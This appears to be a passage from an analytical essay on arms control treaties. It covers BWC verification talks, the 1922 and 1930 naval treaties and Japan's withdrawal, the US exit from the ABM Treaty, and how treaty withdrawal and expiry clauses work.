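Governments returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to consider measures to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, including legally binding ones (Arms Control Today, 2024). In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to use this political opening instead of analysing the proposal's details. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system can't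 create a verification regime that the parties haven't agreed to.

The working group finished its December 2025 session with only about half of its draft report agreed. By February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another working group, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted to verify only the ban itself and the duty to destroy old stocks. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted it to include the treaty's promise to share biological technology for peaceful use. That promise is also central to the old dispute over export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still describes as deeply contested.

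CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed about 90 percent of the text. But the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. The group decides by consensus, so any of these three countries can block the report at the final session, on 7–11 December 2026. If the report passes, it will lead to more talks about verification, and any inspections would still be years away.

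## The naval limits of 1922 and Japan's departure

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build large warships. The treaty ended in 1936 because Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than the American or British one. Secret cheating was never the main threat, because battleships are hard to hide.

### Promises that a rising power cannot make

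States often reopen a bargain when their relative strength changes. A state that expects to grow stronger therefore cannot credibly promise to accept today's terms later, and a state that expects to weaken knows this.

Suppose states A and B have 10 to divide each year if they avoid an arms race. Today a race would leave A with 5 and B with 3, so A can demand as much as 7 in a deal. Once B overtakes A, the figures reverse, and B can demand 7, leaving A with 3. But if A starts a race now, it keeps its lead and gets 5 every year.

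If each year counts for nine-tenths of the one before, A prefers the deal only if B needs at least seven years to overtake it. Otherwise, A does better to race at once. Both would gain from a permanent split of 6 and 4, but B can't convince A that it would keep to it, because once B is stronger, it can get 5 from a race and has no reason to settle for 4.

A long agreement also makes the first round of bargaining harder. In Fearon's model, two states each hold out for the version of a deal they prefer. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay in years is

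**g / (r × (K − g))**

Here K is what the two sides together gain per year from having any deal, g is how much more one side gains per year from the better terms than from the worse, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With K = 11 and g = 1, the expected delay is one year if r is 10 percent and two years if r is 5 percent. States that care more about the future have more to gain from good terms and lose less by waiting for them. For the same reason, they settle faster when the agreement will matter only for a short time.

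### The bargain in Washington

In 1921 the United States had more room to expand its navy than any other power. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, while Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers that it could hardly afford. Japan asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships, the largest warships, and the Americans offered 60 percent.

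Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes Japanese naval officials advising their delegation that a 70 percent ratio was essential, but that a failed conference would be worse than accepting less, because Japan could not match American shipbuilding. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, saw an advantage in tying a much richer rival to a fixed ratio. He accepted 60 percent in return for a freeze on bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines. Without better bases there, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan.

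The negotiators finished in about 90 days, although the treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. The high cost of a naval arms race gave them a reason to hurry. American code-breakers were also reading Japanese cables, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so the Americans didn't need a long stand-off to learn how much Japan would concede.

The text, UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), set these limits and listed the ships to be given up:

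| Country | Capital-ship limit (tons) | Older ships to scrap | Unfinished or planned ships to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 13 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 14 |
| France | 175,000 | None at first | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | None at first | None |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to start no new capital ships until November 1931. Aircraft carriers had their own limits, again with 60 percent for Japan. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936.

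The three largest navies together gave up 76 ships, though they could convert a few to carriers or keep them for training and other non-combat uses. Costlow doubts that the treaty caused much of this restraint, because all three governments already wanted to cut spending. Kato had said that Japan had no chance of completing its planned fleet. These pressures are a good reason not to credit the treaty with all 76 ships. But a government that wants to save money still has to worry that its rivals will keep building, and the treaty removed much of that worry.

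### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Navies could build as many smaller ships as they liked. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to patrol its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese would accept, so the negotiators dropped the idea of limiting total cruiser tonnage.

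Navies soon began building cruisers up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Japan led in their design and intended them as "substitutes" for battleships, according to a historian whom Costlow quotes. Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. American admirals wanted more cruisers, longer-range submarines and better carrier aviation, but Congress funded only two of the eight large cruisers it authorised.

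The treaty still saved money, because cruisers were smaller than battleships and couldn't replace everything the navies had given up. But it limited only one kind of naval strength, and the parties failed to agree on limits for the others at Geneva in 1927.

Some parties may also have built ships larger than they admitted. The treaty measured a ship's weight without fuel, each government reported its own figures, and nobody inspected the ships. Coe and Vaynman note that spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, although the British Admiralty was confident in 1932 that it would notice large ones. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI training compute, states that several parties violated it "either only in spirit or fully" but names no ships. An extra thousand tons would have let a cruiser carry more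 armour, which could matter in battle, but it would have changed the balance of power less than a hidden battleship.

### The London treaty and the Japanese navy

In 1930 the naval powers met in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan again wanted 70 percent of the American level. It got 69.75 percent for these ships overall but only about 60 percent for heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought decisive. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2 percent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935, after which its share would fall.

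The treaty also extended the battleship holiday through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and promised another conference in five years. The compromise gave each side something in the short run, but that conference would take place just as Japan's position in cruisers was about to get worse.

The Japanese navy had been divided since 1922. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to describe how officers, especially on the Naval General Staff, increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry's policy of accepting limits. The leading opponent was Kato Kanji, an admiral who had wept when Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio and declared that war with America had begun. Kato Tomosaburo, who had held the treaty's supporters in the navy together, died in 1923.

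In 1930, opponents of the London treaty argued that the government had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces by overruling Kato Kanji, the navy's chief of staff. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes how Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi overcame them with the help of senior statesmen and public opinion, and Japan ratified the treaty in October. Hamaguchi was shot about six weeks after ratification and died of his wounds months later. Kato's allies then gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

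Public opinion also turned against the treaties. In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and Japan later left the League of Nations when other countries condemned it. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the attack on Manchuria, and tried to regain it from mid-1933. So the admirals encouraged the hostility to the treaties but were not its only source.

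### Notice and departure

By 1934 Japan wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all the major navies. It asked the other powers to join it in ending the Washington treaty, but they refused, and on 29 December it gave notice alone. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called for an end to the ratios and denied that Japan intended to expand its navy.

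The American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries needed equal security, not equal armaments. Davis, the chief American delegate, expanded on this at the second London conference in January 1936. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that distances, coastlines and overseas possessions affect how many ships a country needs, and that an equal fleet would give a clear superiority to a country that geography already protected.

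This was a reasonable argument about defence, but accepting it would have left Japan with a permanently inferior navy, relying on the assurances of its most likely enemy. The Japanese delegation walked out on 15 January, and the limits expired at the end of the year. Britain and the United States agreed on a replacement that still limited the size and guns of individual ships, but Japan was free to build what it liked.

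### Why Japan left

Japan's growing strength only partly explains its departure. The American navy had spent years below its treaty limits while Japan kept building, which narrowed the gap between the fleets. But American shipyards could still produce far more than Japanese ones. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships, and a Japanese spokesman quoted by Papers Past in 1936 complained that even building up to the treaty limits was causing unease in Japan. Kato Tomosaburo had argued that if Japan could not win a building race, a 60 percent ratio was better than what it would get without an agreed ratio, and that argument still applied.

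Japan's decision to leave makes more sense if its leaders misjudged how an arms race would go, or cared more about equality than about the result. American and British leaders also expected to win. In the earlier example, a race leaves the two states with 8 in total, and a deal leaves them with 10. If A expects to get 6 from a race and B expects 5, no deal can satisfy both, because they would need 11.

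Domestic politics best explains the timing. One Japanese cabinet accepted almost the same ratio in 1930 that another rejected in 1934, though the balance of shipbuilding capacity had not reversed in those four years. Defending the treaties in Tokyo, however, had become more dangerous. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that generals and diplomats warned against provoking an arms race, but by the second London conference nobody dared to oppose the admirals.

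The Japanese navy had wanted 70 percent a decade before the invasion of Manchuria, so the conquest can't have created the demand for a larger fleet. It probably did more to rule out a compromise, because it gave Japan more reason to expect a confrontation with the United States over China and gave the Americans less reason to allow Japan a bigger navy. Davis cited the situation in the Far East when he refused.

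Cruisers contributed less directly. As long as Japan could build them freely, it could partly make up for its shortage of battleships. The London treaty removed that option by extending the 60 percent ratio to heavy cruisers, and Kato Kanji attacked this provision. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a March 1930 newspaper report of his complaints about the cruiser ratio and a ban on new submarines before 1936. Limiting the substitutes for battleships made the agreement more complete but removed something that had made the original ratio tolerable.

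The economic case for restraint had also weakened. In the 1920s governments cut naval spending because they thought this would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s they had found that public spending, even on warships, could help an economy recover from the Depression. All three naval powers therefore had less to lose from an arms race than they had in 1922.

### Failure or full term?

Japan ended the treaty lawfully by giving notice, and the limits stayed in force until the earliest date on which they could end. In December 1934, Davis advised Washington not to punish Japan for something it had "a legal right to do". He thought Japan had acted illegally in breaking a different treaty, the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

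The signatories had hoped, however, that the treaty would outlast its minimum term. Their schedule for replacing old battleships ran to 1942, and the treaty would have continued indefinitely if nobody had given notice. It saved money and postponed a naval race for more than a decade, but it did not give the powers a lasting way to adjust their shares. Any of them could call a new conference, but they could change the ratio only if they all agreed.

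Costlow criticizes the treaty more harshly, arguing that it helped cause the Pacific war by discouraging Britain and the United States from arming in time. The freeze on Pacific bases did weaken the American position. But for much of the period the United States built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, and it had almost five years to build more after the limits expired. Hopes for further arms control may have slowed American shipbuilding, as Costlow argues, but tight budgets and a reluctance to provoke Japan also slowed it.

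When the United States did rearm, Japan faced the same problem as the weakening state in the earlier example. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval power would surpass Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

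## The end of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Japan had left the naval treaties because it wanted a larger share than it had, whereas the United States was the stronger party to a treaty that set equal limits.

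### Why rivals would limit their defences

A missile shield can give the other side a reason to build more missiles, because a small shield is most useful to a country that attacks first. Suppose state B has 1,000 nuclear warheads and state A builds 100 interceptors that never miss. If B attacks with everything, 900 warheads get through, so the shield hardly matters. But if A strikes first and destroys 900 of B's warheads on the ground, B can fire back only 100, and the shield stops them all.

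Before A built the shield, B could count on 100 warheads arriving even after a surprise attack. To restore that assurance against A's 100 interceptors, B needs 200 warheads to survive. If a surprise attack can destroy nine in ten, B has to own 2,000 warheads, 1,000 more than before. Real interceptors often miss, but B can't be sure how often, and cautious planners will assume they work well.

The treaty's preamble makes the same connection, calling limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". But not everyone in President Nixon's administration supported the treaty for this reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes two camps. The State Department and the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted to stop them for good. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American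 technology could produce a much better shield than the Soviet one.

Laird and Packard came to accept strict limits because of Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first defensive sites, and the vice president broke the tie. If Congress would fund only a site or two, a treaty could at least limit the Soviet Union to the same number while American research continued.

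### The limits and Article XV

The ABM Treaty (1972) set the same rules for both countries:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Defence of the whole country | Banned, along with any base for one |
| Permitted sites | One around the capital and one around a field of missile silos |
| Interceptors | No more than 100 at each site |
| Systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | No development, testing or deployment |
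| New radars to warn of missile attack | Only on the edge of the country, facing outward |
| Verification | Each side's own satellites and sensors, with no inspectors |

A 1974 protocol cut each country's permitted missile-defence sites from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, then shut down the defences there in 1976, within months of completing them.

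The treaty was of "unlimited duration", but Article XV let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The notice had to describe those events, but no outside body would judge whether they were serious enough. Maurer found that the Defense Department and the National Security Council staff insisted on this clause. Soviet negotiators and the Americans who wanted a permanent ban thought it unnecessary.

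### Star Wars and a new reading of the treaty

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The treaty banned even testing orbiting interceptors, so in 1985 the administration announced a new interpretation. It argued that an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed tests of space weapons based on new technologies, such as lasers, and restricted only their deployment. By late 1988 SDI's planned design included orbiting interceptors.

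Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, concluded from the record that the Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 on a stricter reading. Congress then withheld money for tests allowed only under the new reading, and the Clinton administration dropped that reading in 1993. Maurer considers the negotiating record ambiguous. The new technologies were not ready for serious testing when Reagan left office, so the restriction hindered the programme less than the dispute suggested. The episode shows how a government can loosen a treaty obligation by reinterpreting it, without secretly violating it or withdrawing.

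### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke the treaty more clearly. In July 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

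The Krasnoyarsk radar's main purpose was to warn of missiles coming from the north-east. Michael Krepon, citing a memoir by two former Soviet experts, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the defence minister and the General Staff preferred a cheaper site to a legal one such as Norilsk, in the far north, which had brutal weather and nothing to support construction. Hoffman reports in *The Glasnost tours* (2010) that the CIA had worked most of this out by June 1986, and that a Central Committee official privately admitted the violation that December.

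The ABM Treaty regulated where a warning radar stood and which way it faced, and satellite images could show both. The purpose of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk therefore mattered less than the purpose of the Soviet military's anthrax work at Sverdlovsk, which Western experts argued about for years.

Even so, it took six years to get an admission. Washington refused to conclude another strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union tore down the radar. In 1988 it also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to do so (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*).

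The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* describes Moscow's offer to remove the radar station if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Soviet negotiators had seen no need for a withdrawal clause in 1972, but their government was now willing to give up the radar to have that clause suspended.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, needed the new arms treaty more than he needed the radar. In September 1989 he promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament the next month that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an "open violation". Demolition began in May 1990. The threat to end the ABM Treaty may have helped, but American negotiators also had leverage because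 Gorbachev wanted the new arms treaty.

### From the Soviet collapse to the notice

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to take over its obligations under the ABM Treaty. The Senate never approved the arrangement, and some American opponents argued that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union. The U.S. government kept observing it.

In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, warned that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. On 31 August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American intelligence had not expected the third stage. The following year Congress voted overwhelmingly to deploy a national missile defence "as soon as is technologically possible".

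Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* describes the attempts to fit a missile defence within the treaty. The Clinton administration asked Russia to allow 100 interceptors in Alaska. The treaty already permitted that number, but not there and not to defend the whole country. Russia refused. After two interception tests failed in 2000, Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

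Bush preferred to replace the treaty altogether. Rumsfeld, now defence secretary again, was its most outspoken opponent in the administration, while Secretary of State Colin Powell was thought to be the least keen on withdrawing unilaterally. In August 2001 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, reportedly gave Russia until November to agree to a joint withdrawal. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum, and in October Rumsfeld postponed three tests that would have broken the treaty.

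A November summit with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, failed over testing. Russia wanted to discuss the American tests one by one, and the administration feared this would give Moscow a veto.

Putin said afterwards that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Rumsfeld's account largely supports him. Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, quotes Rumsfeld as saying that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis for withdrawing jointly. But Russia had turned down Clinton's fairly modest amendments when the United States still wanted to save the treaty. By the time Russia became more flexible, the United States had lost interest in amending it.

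In its withdrawal notice, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States listed as its "extraordinary events" the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. It added that some of those seeking such weapons had recently shown they were prepared to use them against the United States. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, cited the attacks of 11 September, which were carried out with airliners rather than missiles. Joseph Biden, then a senator, doubted that these threats met the "supreme interests" test, but conceded that this was a "nice legal argument" that probably wouldn't stop the president.

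### What each factor did

Several explanations for the withdrawal are plausible, and comparing four moments helps to separate them.

| | 1972 | Mid-1980s | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could Moscow afford to answer a shield with more missiles? | Yes | Yes | Barely | Barely |
| Missile threat from smaller states | Low | Low | Growing | Growing |
| Defensive technology | Crude | Immature | Unproven | Unproven, with two recent successes |
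| White House view of the treaty | Divided, but in favour | Unfriendly | Wanted to amend it | Wanted to replace it |
| Withdrawal clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Signed | Stayed in | Sought amendments | Left |

The treaty always had a withdrawal clause, so the clause can't explain why the United States withdrew when it did. A president's hostility to the treaty wasn't enough to end it either, because Reagan disliked its limits and could point to a Soviet violation, yet he stayed in.

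The shift in relative strength meant that the United States had little to lose by leaving. The two arsenals were still close in December 2001, at 5,518 warheads for Russia and 5,948 for the United States under the counting rules of START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty. But Russia was about to lose many of its missiles and submarines to old age and could not afford to replace them. Its defence minister called it "senseless" to waste money on an arms race, and a Russian analyst quoted by Kile said that his country had "lost the last opportunity to pretend that we are equal with the USA". The ABM Treaty had rested on the fear that a missile shield would lead the other side to build more missiles, and by 2001 that fear had faded. In the earlier compliance condition, this means that the United States' payoff without an agreement (N) had risen.

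The new threats lowered the value of staying in (C), since the treaty forbade a defence that many Americans now wanted. They also widened support for missile defence beyond its traditional backers, as the 1999 vote shows. But opposition to the treaty predated these threats. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* says that a study group the foundation sponsored recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, three years before the North Korean launch.

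Technology was a weaker reason for leaving the treaty than supporters of withdrawal claimed. A Pentagon report of August 2000 found the missile defence system too immature to judge how well it would work. Interceptors hit their targets in July and December 2001, but beacons on the mock warheads helped guide them close. The administration replied, reasonably, that it couldn't find out whether sea- or space-based systems would work while the treaty banned testing them. Biden and Carl Levin, another senior Democrat, answered that the treaty was not yet blocking any test the programme needed. That was probably true of most tests in 2001, but would not have stayed true for long. Days after the treaty ended, builders broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska.

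Little changed between 2000 and 2001 except the president and the politics of national security, so the change of administration best explains the timing of the withdrawal. The September 11 attacks then removed an obstacle when Senate Democrats, to show unity, dropped a draft provision requiring congressional approval for tests that would violate the treaty.

### Would it have held without an exit clause?

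The United States could probably have left the ABM Treaty even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. It had other legal arguments, including the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the treaty in the 1980s, and the dissolution of its treaty partner in 1991. No international court could have forced it to stay. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush for withdrawing without Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

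Without the withdrawal clause, leaving the ABM Treaty would have been more embarrassing for Bush, because he would have had to defend breaking it. As it was, Putin could hardly accuse him of that, and publicly acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal. More embarrassment might have delayed the exit or pushed the administration back towards amending the treaty, but it would not have made Russia any better able to counter American missile defences.

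Such a treaty might never have existed, because the officials who demanded the clause supported the limits on the expectation that they would be temporary. Maurer therefore describes the withdrawal as the natural culmination of the treaty's founding principles, at least for those who had wanted to gain time for American technology. That interpretation fits Laird and Packard well, but not the State Department officials who thought they had negotiated a permanent ban.

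### The mild reaction of 2002

The arms race that critics had predicted did not begin in 2002. Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could get past any defence. He wanted economic growth and better relations with the West, and had little to gain from a quarrel he couldn't win. China's response was also restrained.

On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. Such missiles are dangerous in a crisis because one incoming warhead can destroy several of their warheads, which tempts their owner to fire early. But START II had never entered into force. In 2000 the Russian parliament had made it conditional on the US Senate's approval of several 1997 agreements about the ABM Treaty, including one on which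 defences that treaty allowed. The Bush administration rejected that agreement, so START II had already stalled before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended it.

In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed a replacement, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had at first wanted only parallel promises, so Putin gained something by securing a treaty, though it had no verification rules of its own.

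### The later record

Russia showed restraint for about as long as it was short of money. In December 2001 its ministers rejected calls to put several warheads on the Topol-M missile. Around 2010 Russia began deploying the Yars, a closely related missile that carries several.

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. Avangard is a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. All three are designed to go around a missile defence instead of overwhelming it. Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025.

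Defenders of the withdrawal deny that it caused an arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours missile defence, argues that American defences have never started one and that American restraint has never led opponents to stop building. Warhead counts partly support this. The Soviet arsenal grew several times over while the ABM Treaty was in force, to more than 10,000 strategic warheads in 1990, and Russian and American deployed arsenals kept shrinking for years after the treaty ended.

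Critics can reply that the Soviet economy and the end of the Cold War had more to do with both trends. They have long argued that limits on defences made deep cuts possible, because a country can safely give up missiles only if it knows what defences its remaining missiles will face. Bunn's *Foundation for the Future* made this case in 1990, when START I was close to completion. On this view, if the treaty had survived, arsenals would have fallen further or Russia would have deployed fewer new types of weapon.

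The American missile defence is still small. For years it has had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at a single site. Russia could overwhelm them with a fraction of its arsenal, so it did not need gliders and torpedoes to defeat the existing system. Prestige and old Soviet projects probably explain part of Russia's effort to build them. But new weapons take decades to develop, and Russian planners also had to consider what the United States might build once no treaty limited it. The critics are more persuasive about these weapons than about warhead numbers.

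Current American plans have made that concern more serious. Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, includes satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these interceptors the programme's most contentious element. Because the satellites orbit the Earth, most would be out of reach of any given launch, and Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, notes that a constellation of the necessary size does not yet exist. It may never be funded. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that in November 2026 a Republican-led Senate committee drafted a bill that would sharply cut a $17 billion request for the programme. The committee complained that the programme relied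 too heavily on money from a separate budget procedure.

Golden Dome's stated aim also appears limited, judging by the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is meant to kill a country's leaders, and stopping one takes a much smaller shield than stopping Russia's whole arsenal. But a shield built for small attacks could also stop a weakened retaliation, which is why 100 interceptors were enough to alarm state B in the earlier example. New START expired in 2026, so no treaty limits how many long-range missiles Russia can build in response.

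## What withdrawal and expiry clauses do

The United States could lawfully leave the ABM Treaty because it had a withdrawal clause, as most treaties do. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 70 percent have a withdrawal clause and 19 percent have an escape clause. In the chapter on exits, Koremenos reports that only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, have neither clause and no end date.

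### Five ways out

| Device | How a party gets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal after notice | It gives notice and waits | Kyoto Protocol: one year |
| Withdrawal for "extraordinary events" | It names the events that threaten its supreme interests, then waits | ABM Treaty: six months |
| Fixed term | It lets the treaty run out | New START |
| Escape clause | It suspends one duty for a time and remains a party | World Trade Organization rules on import surges |
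| Silence | It depends on general treaty law | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |

A party that withdraws after notice needs nobody's permission and rarely has to give a reason. The notice period, most often six or twelve months, gives the others time to adjust or bargain. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes how the United States moved in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The United States won lower costs and dropped its plan before the notice period ended. Some duties continue after a party leaves. For example, investment treaties often protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years (Helfer, *Flexibility in International Agreements*).

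In practice, an extraordinary-events clause mainly requires the departing state to explain itself in public, as the ABM Treaty's did, although it looks stricter.

Escape clauses suit temporary problems. Under international trade rules, a government may restrict imports of a product for a few years if a sudden surge seriously harms its own producers. A similar clause would work badly in an arms treaty, because a state that suspended its missile limit for a year would still have any extra missiles it built in that time.

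### The default rules

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies rules for cases that a treaty's text doesn't settle. Under Article 54, a party can leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an attempt to leave in any other way has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops complying.

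Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with no exit clause. A party can't withdraw from one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. The lawyers who prepared the Convention disagreed about which treaties would allow withdrawal. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed lists under which states could leave alliances and trade treaties, but not peace, boundary or disarmament treaties. The final text has no lists, so lawyers still argue about each case.

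North Korea tested Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee decided that it couldn't leave. Other human rights treaties of the period had withdrawal clauses, so the committee thought the drafters had omitted one from the Covenant on purpose. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result through Article 54, reasoning that North Korea needed the consent of every other party.

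Governments have left organisations whose treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and three Soviet allies left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s. All four soon returned. The organisations treated their departures as temporary absences and collected part of the missed dues.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party seek to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally since it agreed to it. The party must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. It cannot use this argument to escape a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change. Hungary made the argument after abandoning a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. In 1997 the International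 Court of Justice ruled that the end of communism and the project's poorer economic prospects had not transformed Hungary's duties enough. A state that had only grown stronger since signing would probably fail too.

### The price of an easy exit

A state takes less of a risk by joining a treaty if it can leave when the treaty turns out badly. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, therefore sees exit clauses as helping cooperation as well as threatening it. With this protection, more states should join and members should accept deeper duties. But the other members can also leave, or threaten to, when compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives everyone less reason to invest in complying.

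Suppose a state spends 6 to convert its missile factories and gains 2 a year from its rival's restraint, so it needs three years to recover the cost. If the rival can leave at six months' notice, the state can count on a gain of only 1, so it may convert fewer factories or refuse to sign. With three years' notice, it could safely convert them all, but it would have to wait three years to leave if the treaty went wrong.

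Some evidence suggests that states care more about their partners' exits than their own. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those that required more than a year's notice of withdrawal. This counts against the claim that easy exit attracts members. But only about 2 percent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required such long notice, so other features of those treaties could explain the result. States also preferred whatever kind of exit clause they had signed before, which suggests that habit plays a part.

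Exit clauses can also protect weak members even if no one uses them. Suppose membership of an organisation is worth 4 to a small state, and the majority wants a new policy that would make it worth 6 less. If the state couldn't leave, it would end up with −2. If it can leave freely and the majority wants to keep it, the majority has to limit the loss to 4. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, use a model of this kind to predict that exit clauses will be more common where a majority can outvote a member. Their data on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 fit the prediction. Where decisions need unanimity, a weak state already has a veto and needs an exit clause less.

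### What a rising state asks for

A state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by committing to today's terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that, before joining, such a state will often demand an easier exit or a larger share of the gains.

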